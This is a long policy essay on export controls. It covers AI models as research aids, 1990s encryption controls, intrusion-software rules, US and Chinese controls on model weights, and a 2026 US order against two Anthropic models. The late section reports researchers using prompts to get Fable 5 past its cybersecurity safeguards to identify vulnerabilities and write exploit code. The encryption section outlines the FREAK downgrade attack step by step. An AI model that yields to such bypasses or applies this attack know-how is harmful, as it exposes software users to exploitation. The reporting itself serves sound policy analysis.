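An AI model can weaken this natural barrier by answering questions. Unlike a paper, a model can read the error messages from a failed training run, ask for more detail and suggest what to try next, much as an experienced colleague would. Some of this knowledge was already written down, but it was scattered across manuals, bug reports and forum posts, and people learned it from colleagues because that was quicker than searching. A model trained on those documents can bring it together.

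The model can also do the work itself, so the user doesn't need to learn the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised a milder form of this, in which tasks that once took expertise become easier because the equipment they require is now an ordinary product. A laboratory can give a coding model a slow training program, as Anthropic does in its speed test, and get back a faster program without understanding what changed. The task suits a model because it gives quick, measurable results, which replace much of the practice a person would need.

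The barrier remains higher where feedback is slow, expensive or ambiguous. The effects of an early choice in a large training run may not appear for weeks, and a laboratory cannot repeat the run hundreds of times to test that choice. Someone also has to notice when the model states a guess as fact, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in Anthropic's own use. An experienced engineer might catch such a mistake before it wasted a month of computing, but a team that relied on the model because its members lacked experience might not. Chip manufacturing also depends on physical skills that a model can explain but cannot perform by itself.

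A model probably removes much of the barrier in software engineering but less of it in research judgement or manufacturing. Researchers could test this directly by giving teams without frontier experience the same computers and published papers, letting only some use a strong model, and comparing how many in each group complete a large training run.

A developer can also cut off a laboratory's future help from a hosted model by closing its account, whereas a student who returns home keeps what a professor taught. The laboratory still has the code and explanations it already received, and closing the account achieves little if the laboratory can run an open-weight model of similar ability.

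The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are poorly suited to restricting AI models' help with AI research. If a model's answer only combines published information, that information remains outside the regulations. The EAR also generally don't control services, including work a model does for a researcher, although software the model provides could still need a licence. A stricter rule would have to cover the help itself, even when it includes no secret information.

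### Effects on hiring, collaboration and openness

The clearest evidence that export controls affect hiring comes from defence-related engineering. At the University of Notre Dame's Center for Flow Physics and Control, six of eight projects were under export control in 2012, and US citizens made up 80% of the graduate students. The director, Thomas Corke, turned down applicants from the Middle East because it was "just too difficult" to get them approval or confine them to basic research. As a result, the centre also lost those applicants for its two projects without controls.

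Roth argued that such policies harm American research, and said foreign applicants to the Tennessee laboratory were generally much better than American ones. Roth had an obvious interest in making that argument, but the university had encouraged its professors to recruit abroad because many of the best American engineering students took jobs in industry.

The prosecution also made universities more cautious. Representatives of more than 75 universities attended government presentations about the case. The University of Arizona began requiring online training for people on export-controlled projects, and the University of Tennessee strengthened its contract reviews. On its lawyers' advice, Tennessee shredded Roth's office library, about 200 cubic feet of books, notebooks and articles.

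Uncertainty about the exemption can affect research that does not need a licence. Universities told GAO in 2020 that some Defense Department officials misunderstood the term "fundamental research", which could limit the work universities did for the department. The department acknowledged that its officials had been inconsistent. A university in this position may turn down a contract that restricts publication, or accept it and exclude some of its foreign researchers.

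Academics have had some success in resisting stricter rules. In the mid-2000s Commerce considered judging people by their country of birth, which would have made the Iranian-born Canadian in the example laboratory count as Iranian. It also considered controlling any one of the six activities in the definition of "use", so a lesson in operating the instrument could have required a licence. Many scientists warned that a strict interpretation could severely disrupt university research, and Commerce dropped both ideas in May 2006.

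This evidence shows that the rules changed how some universities recruited and worked, but it doesn't show how many discoveries or collaborations the country lost. Notre Dame's centre is one group in a field closely tied to weapons, and much of its work was subject to export controls. A university AI group that publishes everything may never apply for a licence. A nationality restriction on the models it uses would affect it much more, because the exemption for its research would not guarantee all its members access to the same tools. The June 2026 order imposed such a restriction by barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

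## Export controls on encryption and hacking tools

Export law exempts most published research, but until 2000 the United States refused to extend that exemption fully to encryption software. In 2013 it joined 40 other countries in controlling software for breaking into computers. The encryption controls slowed the spread of encryption products but not of knowledge about encryption. The controls on hacking tools also threatened the work of people who find and repair security flaws, and governments spent years rewriting the rules.

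### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Engineers measure a key's length in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

In the early 1990s the State Department's Munitions List covered mostly weapons, but also software that could keep messages secret, which companies needed a licence to export. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would decline in the long run, so they were trying to gain time.

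In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to relax the rules for mass-market programs that used 40-bit keys. These programs could exchange the 40-bit keys using a separate public-key method with keys of up to 512 bits. The council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could use stronger encryption for transactions, and the rules were also looser for software that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering.

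The controls affected some software that the government meant to allow. The program Kerberos, for example, verifies users' identities but can also encrypt their connections. To avoid trouble, most sites that distributed it removed all its encryption code, including the part needed to verify identities. The State Department also claimed control over programs without encryption if they had an interface that let users add it.

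### What 40 bits meant to an attacker

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who knows the encryption method can try them one by one until the message becomes readable. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys per second. The time needed to test every key was

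2⁴⁰ / 830,000 ≈ 1.32 million seconds ≈ 15 days.

On average, an attacker finds the key after testing half of the possible keys, and the student found it in eight days. An intelligence agency with 1,000 such computers could have tested every key in 22 minutes.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the student's computer to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years |
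| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

Encryption held to a fixed key length gives less protection every year because computers get faster. The council assumed that the computing speed available for a given price doubled every 18 months, so 16 extra bits would offset 24 years of progress. It recommended easy export for products with 56-bit keys, which it expected to be good enough for most purposes for about a decade. That was too optimistic. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Its chips were designed only to test keys, which made it far faster than general-purpose computers at the same price.

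### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. He hurried to finish it because a Senate bill urged communications companies to give the government access to the plain text of messages. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal investigators examined whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules.

Zimmermann (1995) observed in *Author's preface to the book* that the investigation may have made PGP more popular. It also came too late to affect the program's development. Volunteers around the world had been adding to the code since the first release, and by 1994 very little of Zimmermann's original work remained. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without filing charges.

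Meanwhile, Zimmermann's supporters had found a way to export PGP's code on paper. An engineer named Philip Karn had tested the rules by asking the State Department about a textbook containing complete encryption programs and a diskette with the same programs. In 1994 the department ruled that the textbook could be exported freely, but the diskette needed a licence. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book that people could scan back into a computer. Zimmermann thought the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book anyone could find in a library.

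The foreword warned readers that the publisher had not yet obtained a ruling that the book of PGP source code could be exported. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, reported from the University of Bremen that international distributors were selling it anyway, and described reconstructing the program from its pages. Two years later, the company that then owned PGP published version 5.0 the same way. According to Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, copies of that book reached Europe legally, and people there turned it back into code. The ban on exporting the code electronically had added some scanning and proofreading to their work.

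### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish the source code and the papers explaining it. The department treated Snuffle as a munition that required a licence, and in 1995 Bernstein sued.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes the early rulings. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. In December, she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking) because they lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Just before that ruling, the government moved regulation of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Bernstein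 challenged Commerce's rules too and won again in 1997, but the government kept enforcing them during its appeal.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher wrote that Commerce's rules operated as "a prepublication licensing scheme". But the judges stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Bernstein had a strong case because he wanted to publish source code that other scientists could read and discuss, while a company selling programs that only a computer can read would have had a weaker one.

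The famous ruling did not last as a precedent. The court withdrew the opinion later in 1999, after the government asked for a rehearing before more judges, according to the citation in IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Commerce then relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the challenge to the rules back to a lower court.

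The government relaxed the controls in January 2000. Companies could export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and people could post publicly available source code online once they had notified the government. Exports to embargoed countries remained prohibited.

### How the weakened versions caused flaws in 2015

In the 1990s Netscape designed SSL, which protects connections between browsers and websites. Because American servers had to communicate with both domestic and exported browsers, Netscape gave SSL a strong mode and a weaker "export" mode. At the start of each connection, the browser listed the modes it supported and the server chose one. After 2000 no law required the export mode, but many server operators left it on so that old software would still work.

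In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which forced modern browsers into that mode. Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains it in roughly these steps:

1. A browser asks a website for a strong connection.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the request to ask for the export mode.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit public key.
4. The browser should reject this key because it did not ask for one, but a bug in software from Apple and the OpenSSL project makes the browser accept it.
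5. The attacker factors the key, which means finding the two prime numbers whose product it contains, and can then read and alter the traffic.

Factoring a 512-bit key took about seven and a half hours on rented computers and cost $104. This was too slow to attack a live connection, but many servers used the same weak key until they were restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and use it repeatedly. Of 14 million websites with browser-trusted certificates, 36.7% supported the export mode, including the public website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that had wanted the limits.

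Researchers announced a related attack, Logjam, two months later. It targets Diffie-Hellman, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over a public connection. The browser and server both use a large public prime number, which had at most 512 bits in the export mode. The server signed the prime, but its signature did not cover the mode. An attacker could therefore ask the server for the export mode and tell the browser that the server had chosen the normal one.

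Most of the computation needed to break an export-mode connection depends only on the prime number it uses, and two primes accounted for 92% of the popular sites that allowed the mode. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week of computing on each of those primes, after which they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. The attack worked against 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular.

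Both FREAK and Logjam worked only against servers that had an export mode. The export rules weren't the only cause of these flaws, since FREAK also relied on a programming bug and Logjam on a mistake in the design of the protocol. The restriction lasted less than a decade in its 40-bit form, but government and commercial websites still had weaknesses because of it 15 years after its repeal.

### What the encryption controls achieved

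The National Research Council judged that the export controls slowed the use of strong encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of world sales of information technology, and few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found none. Most people use the encryption that comes with their other software, so weakening American products affected many users.

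Critics replied that encryption was already available everywhere. The security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The council examined brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found many that handled keys badly, including a British product that accepted a one-character key. It did not think that comparable American products were better on average. However, fewer people used these stand-alone products because they were less convenient than encryption built into a browser or word processor.

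It is hard to say how much the controls reduced use abroad, because few people encrypted their messages in the United States either, where strong encryption was legal. The 40-bit rule could have delayed strong mass-market products abroad by at most roughly eight years, from 1992 to 2000. Five years or less is more plausible, because there was little demand before online shopping began in the mid-1990s.

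The controls had the least effect on the governments that American intelligence most wanted to monitor. Major powers designed their own encryption, and some foreign targets already used systems that were practically unbreakable. The controls mostly affected ordinary users and businesses, who depended on what American companies sold.

Americans also got weaker products. Netscape limited its downloadable browser to 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. It sold Americans a stronger boxed version, but most used the download. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. Supporting two versions was expensive, and about half of American software sales were abroad, so companies had good reason to sell the weak version everywhere.

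Some encryption development moved overseas. The American encryption company RSA Data Security hired foreign developers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it, according to Green. It also announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund encryption software developed by Chinese government scientists.

The council concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but not contain the spread of knowledge. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually, to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust. The same argument supports restricting a model's help with AI research.

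### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

The controls on hacking tools were first aimed at surveillance software. During the Arab Spring of 2011, activists found that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software bought from Western companies. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, to add such software to its control list. The group's decisions aren't legally binding, so each member writes its own rules.

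Wassenaar defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracts data or changes how a program normally runs so that it carries out outside instructions. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), the entry controlled the systems and software used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, as well as technology for developing it. It did not control intrusion software itself, since the aim was to control a spyware company's toolkit without controlling every piece of malicious code.

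But defenders use much of the same technology. Specialists test a company's security by breaking into its network with permission. Antivirus products change how other programs run. Researchers who find a flaw often prove it is real by writing an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of it.

The US draft rule of May 2015 made the problem worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring licences for exports to every country except Canada, and counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. BIS would also refuse licences by default for anything with zero-day capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. EFF (2015) argued that the draft went well beyond what Wassenaar required and what Britain had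 adopted.

Martin and Willis (2015), who worked on export compliance and browser security at Google, estimated that the company might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, because the draft rule could have covered its emails, code reviews, bug reports and even some conversations in person. They argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it, or to discuss one with colleagues in another country.

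The exemption for published information did not solve this. A researcher who finds a serious flaw normally tells the manufacturer privately and publishes only once a fix is available, because publishing earlier would help attackers. Under the draft, the researcher could have published the details without a licence but might have needed one to warn a foreign manufacturer privately. Academics pointed out that some findings are never published, because companies share them only with the client or manufacturer.

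Even supporters of the controls had doubts. Privacy International had campaigned against the sale of spyware to repressive governments, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) complained that the draft rules lacked clear protection for security research.

### Repairing the entry

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft after many objections. In 2016 American negotiators, now accompanied by security experts, asked the other Wassenaar members for narrower language, but the members did not agree to it until December 2017. The new text replaced "operate or communicate with" intrusion software with "command and control", a narrower term for controlling it remotely. It also exempted software that installs updates authorised by a system's owner.

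The most important change exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls. Vulnerability disclosure means sharing information about a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, and cyber incident response means sharing information needed to deal with an attack. The controls still covered the same kind of information when someone shared it for another purpose.

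The United States adopted the entry in October 2021, nearly eight years after Wassenaar agreed to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that the controls do not cover published software and technology. Exporters can send controlled tools to private customers in most countries without a licence, but generally not to government customers in listed countries. This general permission also does not apply when an exporter knows that a customer will use a tool on a system without the system owner's authorisation.

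The final rule therefore depends more on who receives a tool and why than on what the tool can do, which suits the original concern about spyware. It is much less clear whether the controls reduced the spyware trade. The European Union had controlled intrusion software since 2015, but Hinck noted continuing reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to rulers in the Middle East. A licensing rule does not stop a sale if the exporter's government approves it.

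### Published code and help from a hosted model

Once PGP's source code was abroad, the American government could not take it back. Each copy worked as well as the original, and programmers could improve it without Zimmermann's help. A laboratory that uses Claude through Anthropic's servers never has a copy of the model, so Anthropic can end Claude's help by closing the account. The laboratory would still have Claude's earlier answers, but it could no longer get new ones.

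A hosted service is also easier to correct. In 2015 the operators of millions of servers had to turn off the export mode, and users had to update their browsers. When Anthropic changed the fallback for flagged requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, it could make the change on its own servers. A hosted service can also give customers different levels of help without the expense of selling two versions of a program, so American users need not get a weaker model just because foreign users do.

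These advantages disappear if someone else releases an open-weight model that is equally good at AI research, because users can copy it as freely as PGP. Hosting also does not restrict the large AI laboratories, which can use their own models, much as the major powers designed their own encryption.

The Bernstein case would probably be little help to a customer whom Anthropic refuses, because the First Amendment limits the government, not private companies. A law that required Anthropic to withhold answers would raise a harder question. Anthropic or a user could argue that an explanation of a training method is speech, much as Bernstein argued about source code. The government could reply that it was regulating a technical service and leaving people free to publish whatever they knew.

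The amended Wassenaar entry could be a model for exempting safety researchers and evaluators, because it protects defensive work even when that work involves the same information as an attack. But export law can rely on people to judge their own purpose and later punish those who lie about it, whereas a classifier has to allow or block a request within seconds. An AI developer would have to verify users before giving them access, or review an account's later activity for signs that a stated purpose was false.

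## Export controls on AI models in the United States and China

Export controls on encryption and hacking tools applied to programs that a company could send abroad. The United States and China have since tried to treat AI models in a similar way. In January 2025 the United States issued a general rule on the weights of the most powerful closed models, then abandoned it before anyone had to comply. China proposed broader controls in October 2026. Neither measure would stop a foreign laboratory from using a hosted model to help with its research.

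### The American rule of January 2025

BIS issued its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, the rule was meant to balance national security against innovation and the responsible spread of the technology. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but BIS also added a control on the weights of certain closed models (those whose weights are not published).

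The control began at 10²⁶ training operations. An operation is roughly one addition or multiplication, and a common estimate of the total is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in this calculation. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a large training run, so 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

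A training-compute threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate the total number of operations before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Better training methods and distillation produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models as capable as those it once covered.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* required a licence to export covered weights to any country, and BIS planned to refuse licences by default. An exception let companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries keep weights in data centres across much of the world if they met security conditions. The rule also applied to some weights produced abroad in facilities that relied on American technology, which could include a data centre running on American-designed chips.

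The control exempted open-weight models, however much computing was used to train them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so more closed models would have become exempt each time a stronger open-weight model was released.

### Why serving a model is not exporting it

When someone in another country uses a hosted model, they exchange text with it while the weights stay on the developer's server. BIS has held since 2009 that a company renting out computing power over the internet is not exporting the computers, and the 2025 rule similarly did not restrict remote use of models. Ordinary advice on training a model would rarely count as an export either.

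The law therefore depended on where the weights were. Suppose an American developer served customers in Brazil from a data centre in Virginia, then copied the weights to São Paulo to answer them faster. The copying would be an export, even though the customers would get the same help as before.

Restricting the export of model weights makes sense as a way to prevent theft or copying, because a developer loses control of a model once someone else has the weights. But a laboratory can get a model's help with its training code without having the weights.

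### What followed the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries placed in a second tier. Nobody ever had to comply with the control on weights, so its effectiveness was never tested.

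No general control on model weights appears to have replaced the rescinded rule. On the day it announced the rescission, BIS issued guidance warning cloud companies that they might need a licence to let a Chinese developer train a model on advanced chips, if they knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 it loosened its licensing policy for some chips sold to China. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the approach of Trump's second term as "more aggressive and transactional" than the 2025 framework, with access to chips increasingly dependent on approval from Washington. In June 2026 the US government issued an order to restrict foreign access to two named models.

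Congress has concentrated on remote access to chips. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one in a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia, because renting is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is designed to let BIS require licences for this kind of use.

The bill is aimed at computing power rather than advice, but its approach could in principle extend to models. If BIS put weights back on the control list and had authority over remote access to listed items, it could argue that sending a question to a model is remote access to its weights. The controls would then cover serving a model to foreign users as well as exporting it, but BIS would need a way to decide which of many millions of those users needed a licence.

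### What China proposed in October 2026

China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, since 2001. The July 2025 revision, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates, added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. The main AI entries are these:

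| Technology | Proposed treatment | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Licence | At least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations |
| Models trained on sensitive data | Ban for "core data", licence for "important data" | Models of any size |
| Agents | Licence | Among other tests, splitting a task into at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents or using at least 200 outside tools |
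| Agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Ban | Agents that reach a high performance level |
| AI chip design | Licence | Designs at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | Licence | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

A large model needs to meet only one of the tests in its row. The parameter test counts every parameter, including those not used for a given token. Training a model that has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its parameter count.

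The top-ten test adjusts automatically as models improve, which the American threshold did not, but it can produce odd results. A model could need a licence in March and not in June because competitors had released better ones, and if American models filled the top ten, the test would cover no Chinese models. The results would also depend heavily on which evaluations the ministries accepted and whether they counted several versions of one model separately.

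Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, applied the tests to current Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would have little effect on DeepSeek's model or on the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, because it does not cover technology already in the public domain. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not use that exemption.

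China's commerce ministry told reporters what counts as an export, in answers that the state broadcaster's CCTV News published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The main test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a company using its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. Offering the model through an API, a website, an app or a software subscription does not count, nor does putting a lightweight version on a user's device.

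According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The October draft leaves that access open, so these companies can keep selling their services abroad.

### Registration and the sale of Manus

Most of the draft has no legal force yet. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described the controls as proposals on 2 November, and the ministries took comments until 15 November. But since the day the draft appeared, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. They decide for themselves whether a transfer is covered. The ministry's examples of covered transfers are selling a technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for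 use abroad, and letting its owner come under foreign control.

These examples closely match the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind it moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. According to Rong, in April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and by August Manus was independent again. A catalogue entry for agents would let officials address such a transfer before the technology and staff left China.

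Registration seems to have been quick for at least two companies. On 23 October, a week after the announcement, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that reported the same for DeepSeek. These cases suggest that the burden is light for large companies that the authorities want to see succeed abroad, but they are weak evidence of how a small laboratory would fare. Because registration is not a licence, they also do not show how strictly officials would apply the final rules.

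### One laboratory seeking help with a training run

Suppose a laboratory in Brazil has 12,000 advanced chips and plans to train a language model for three months. Its engineers need to divide the model among the chips, choose how strongly each training step changes the weights, and recover when hardware fails. The American rule treated Brazil as neither an exempt ally nor a country under an arms embargo. The table shows how each set of controls would treat the laboratory's options.

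| Where the help comes from | US rule, if enforced | Chinese draft, if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a hosted model | Allowed | Allowed |
| A closed model above the threshold, installed in the laboratory | Licence, normally refused | Licence |
| An open-weight model that is already public | Allowed | Allowed |
| A new open-weight release | Allowed | Allowed, with an automatic licence for the developer |
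| A published paper on training methods | Allowed | Allowed |
| A developer's unpublished design for the cluster | Outside the rule on weights | Licence |

The laboratory would probably start with a hosted model, because that is easiest and needs no special equipment. It could send its configuration files and error messages to an American or Chinese model and get advice throughout the three months. Anthropic's filter on frontier model development could interrupt this work, but neither government's rule would.

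The American and Chinese rules differ more over know-how. The American rule listed weights but not the methods used to produce them, so an engineer would need a licence to share unpublished advice only if some other control applied. China's draft also lists technology for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, and the laboratory has 12,000. A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to hand over its unpublished design, though it might qualify for an automatic one if it worked with the laboratory on a joint research project using foreign resources.

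Neither rule was designed to stop the laboratory from training its own model. At the speed used in the earlier calculation, 12,000 chips would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Even if the laboratory rented the chips in the United States and took the closed weights home, the weights would be below the American threshold.

### Why both governments exempted open publication

Part of the reason is practical, since the government cannot use an export licence to recall published weights, just as it could not recall PGP's source code. American export law already excludes most published technology, and requiring a licence to publish weights might have led to a First Amendment challenge like the one Bernstein brought over encryption code. BIS also had to consider the American companies and universities that build on open models.

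China has a stronger commercial reason for the exemption. Its developers have gained users abroad with cheap models that anyone can download, and requiring permission for every release would weaken that advantage. The ministry presents the exemption as support for open-source innovation. The choice to exempt these models was getting harder by July, when Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts were warning of a possible change in regulation as models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came close to matching the most capable models.

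China kept more control over future releases than the United States would have. The exemption covers only what is already public, so a developer would need a licence to publish a new restricted model, even if the ministry grants it automatically. Token Runner points out this distinction, which news reports of an "open-source exemption" can obscure. If officials later decided that a model was too dangerous or valuable to publish, they could withhold automatic approval without building a new system.

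The exemption for open-weight models makes export controls much less effective at slowing proliferation. According to Rong, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is among the ten best models in the world, and its licence lets anyone use and modify it. A laboratory can download its weights, which take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, train the model further on its own code, and ask it about training infrastructure in private. A foreign bank that wanted to install a closed model of similar ability would face more restrictions than that laboratory, even if the bank's contract forbade it to copy the weights.

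Open models weaken a control on closed weights more when the best open model is close to the closed ones in capability. The American rule accounted for this by exempting closed models that open ones had overtaken, which would have spared companies from applying for licences that protected nothing. It also meant that a developer anywhere in the world, including China, could have narrowed the American control by publishing a better open model.

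## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American and Chinese rules on model weights did not stop foreigners from using hosted models. But on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

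The government was reportedly concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, not about the model's help with AI research. The case is therefore good evidence of how a government can cut off access to a hosted model, but weak evidence on whether doing so slows AI research.

### The shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes hours of unsuccessful talks early on Friday 12 June, in which officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that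 the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

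### What the two sides disagreed about

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The next day, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. By his account, the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

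Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that no developer could promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a similar weakness, nobody could release a new one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

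Anthropic later tested its claim about other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. These are the company's own tests, though a security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also thought Amazon's staff had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI".

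The government could fairly answer that a bypass with a harmless first result might later unlock something worse, but it published no evidence that this one did. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler attributed such assessments to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's researchers also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

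Anthropic and the US government were already in a separate dispute when the order was issued. Earlier in the year, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic was challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball as saying he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or was "extreme national-security hawkery".

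### How the controls ended

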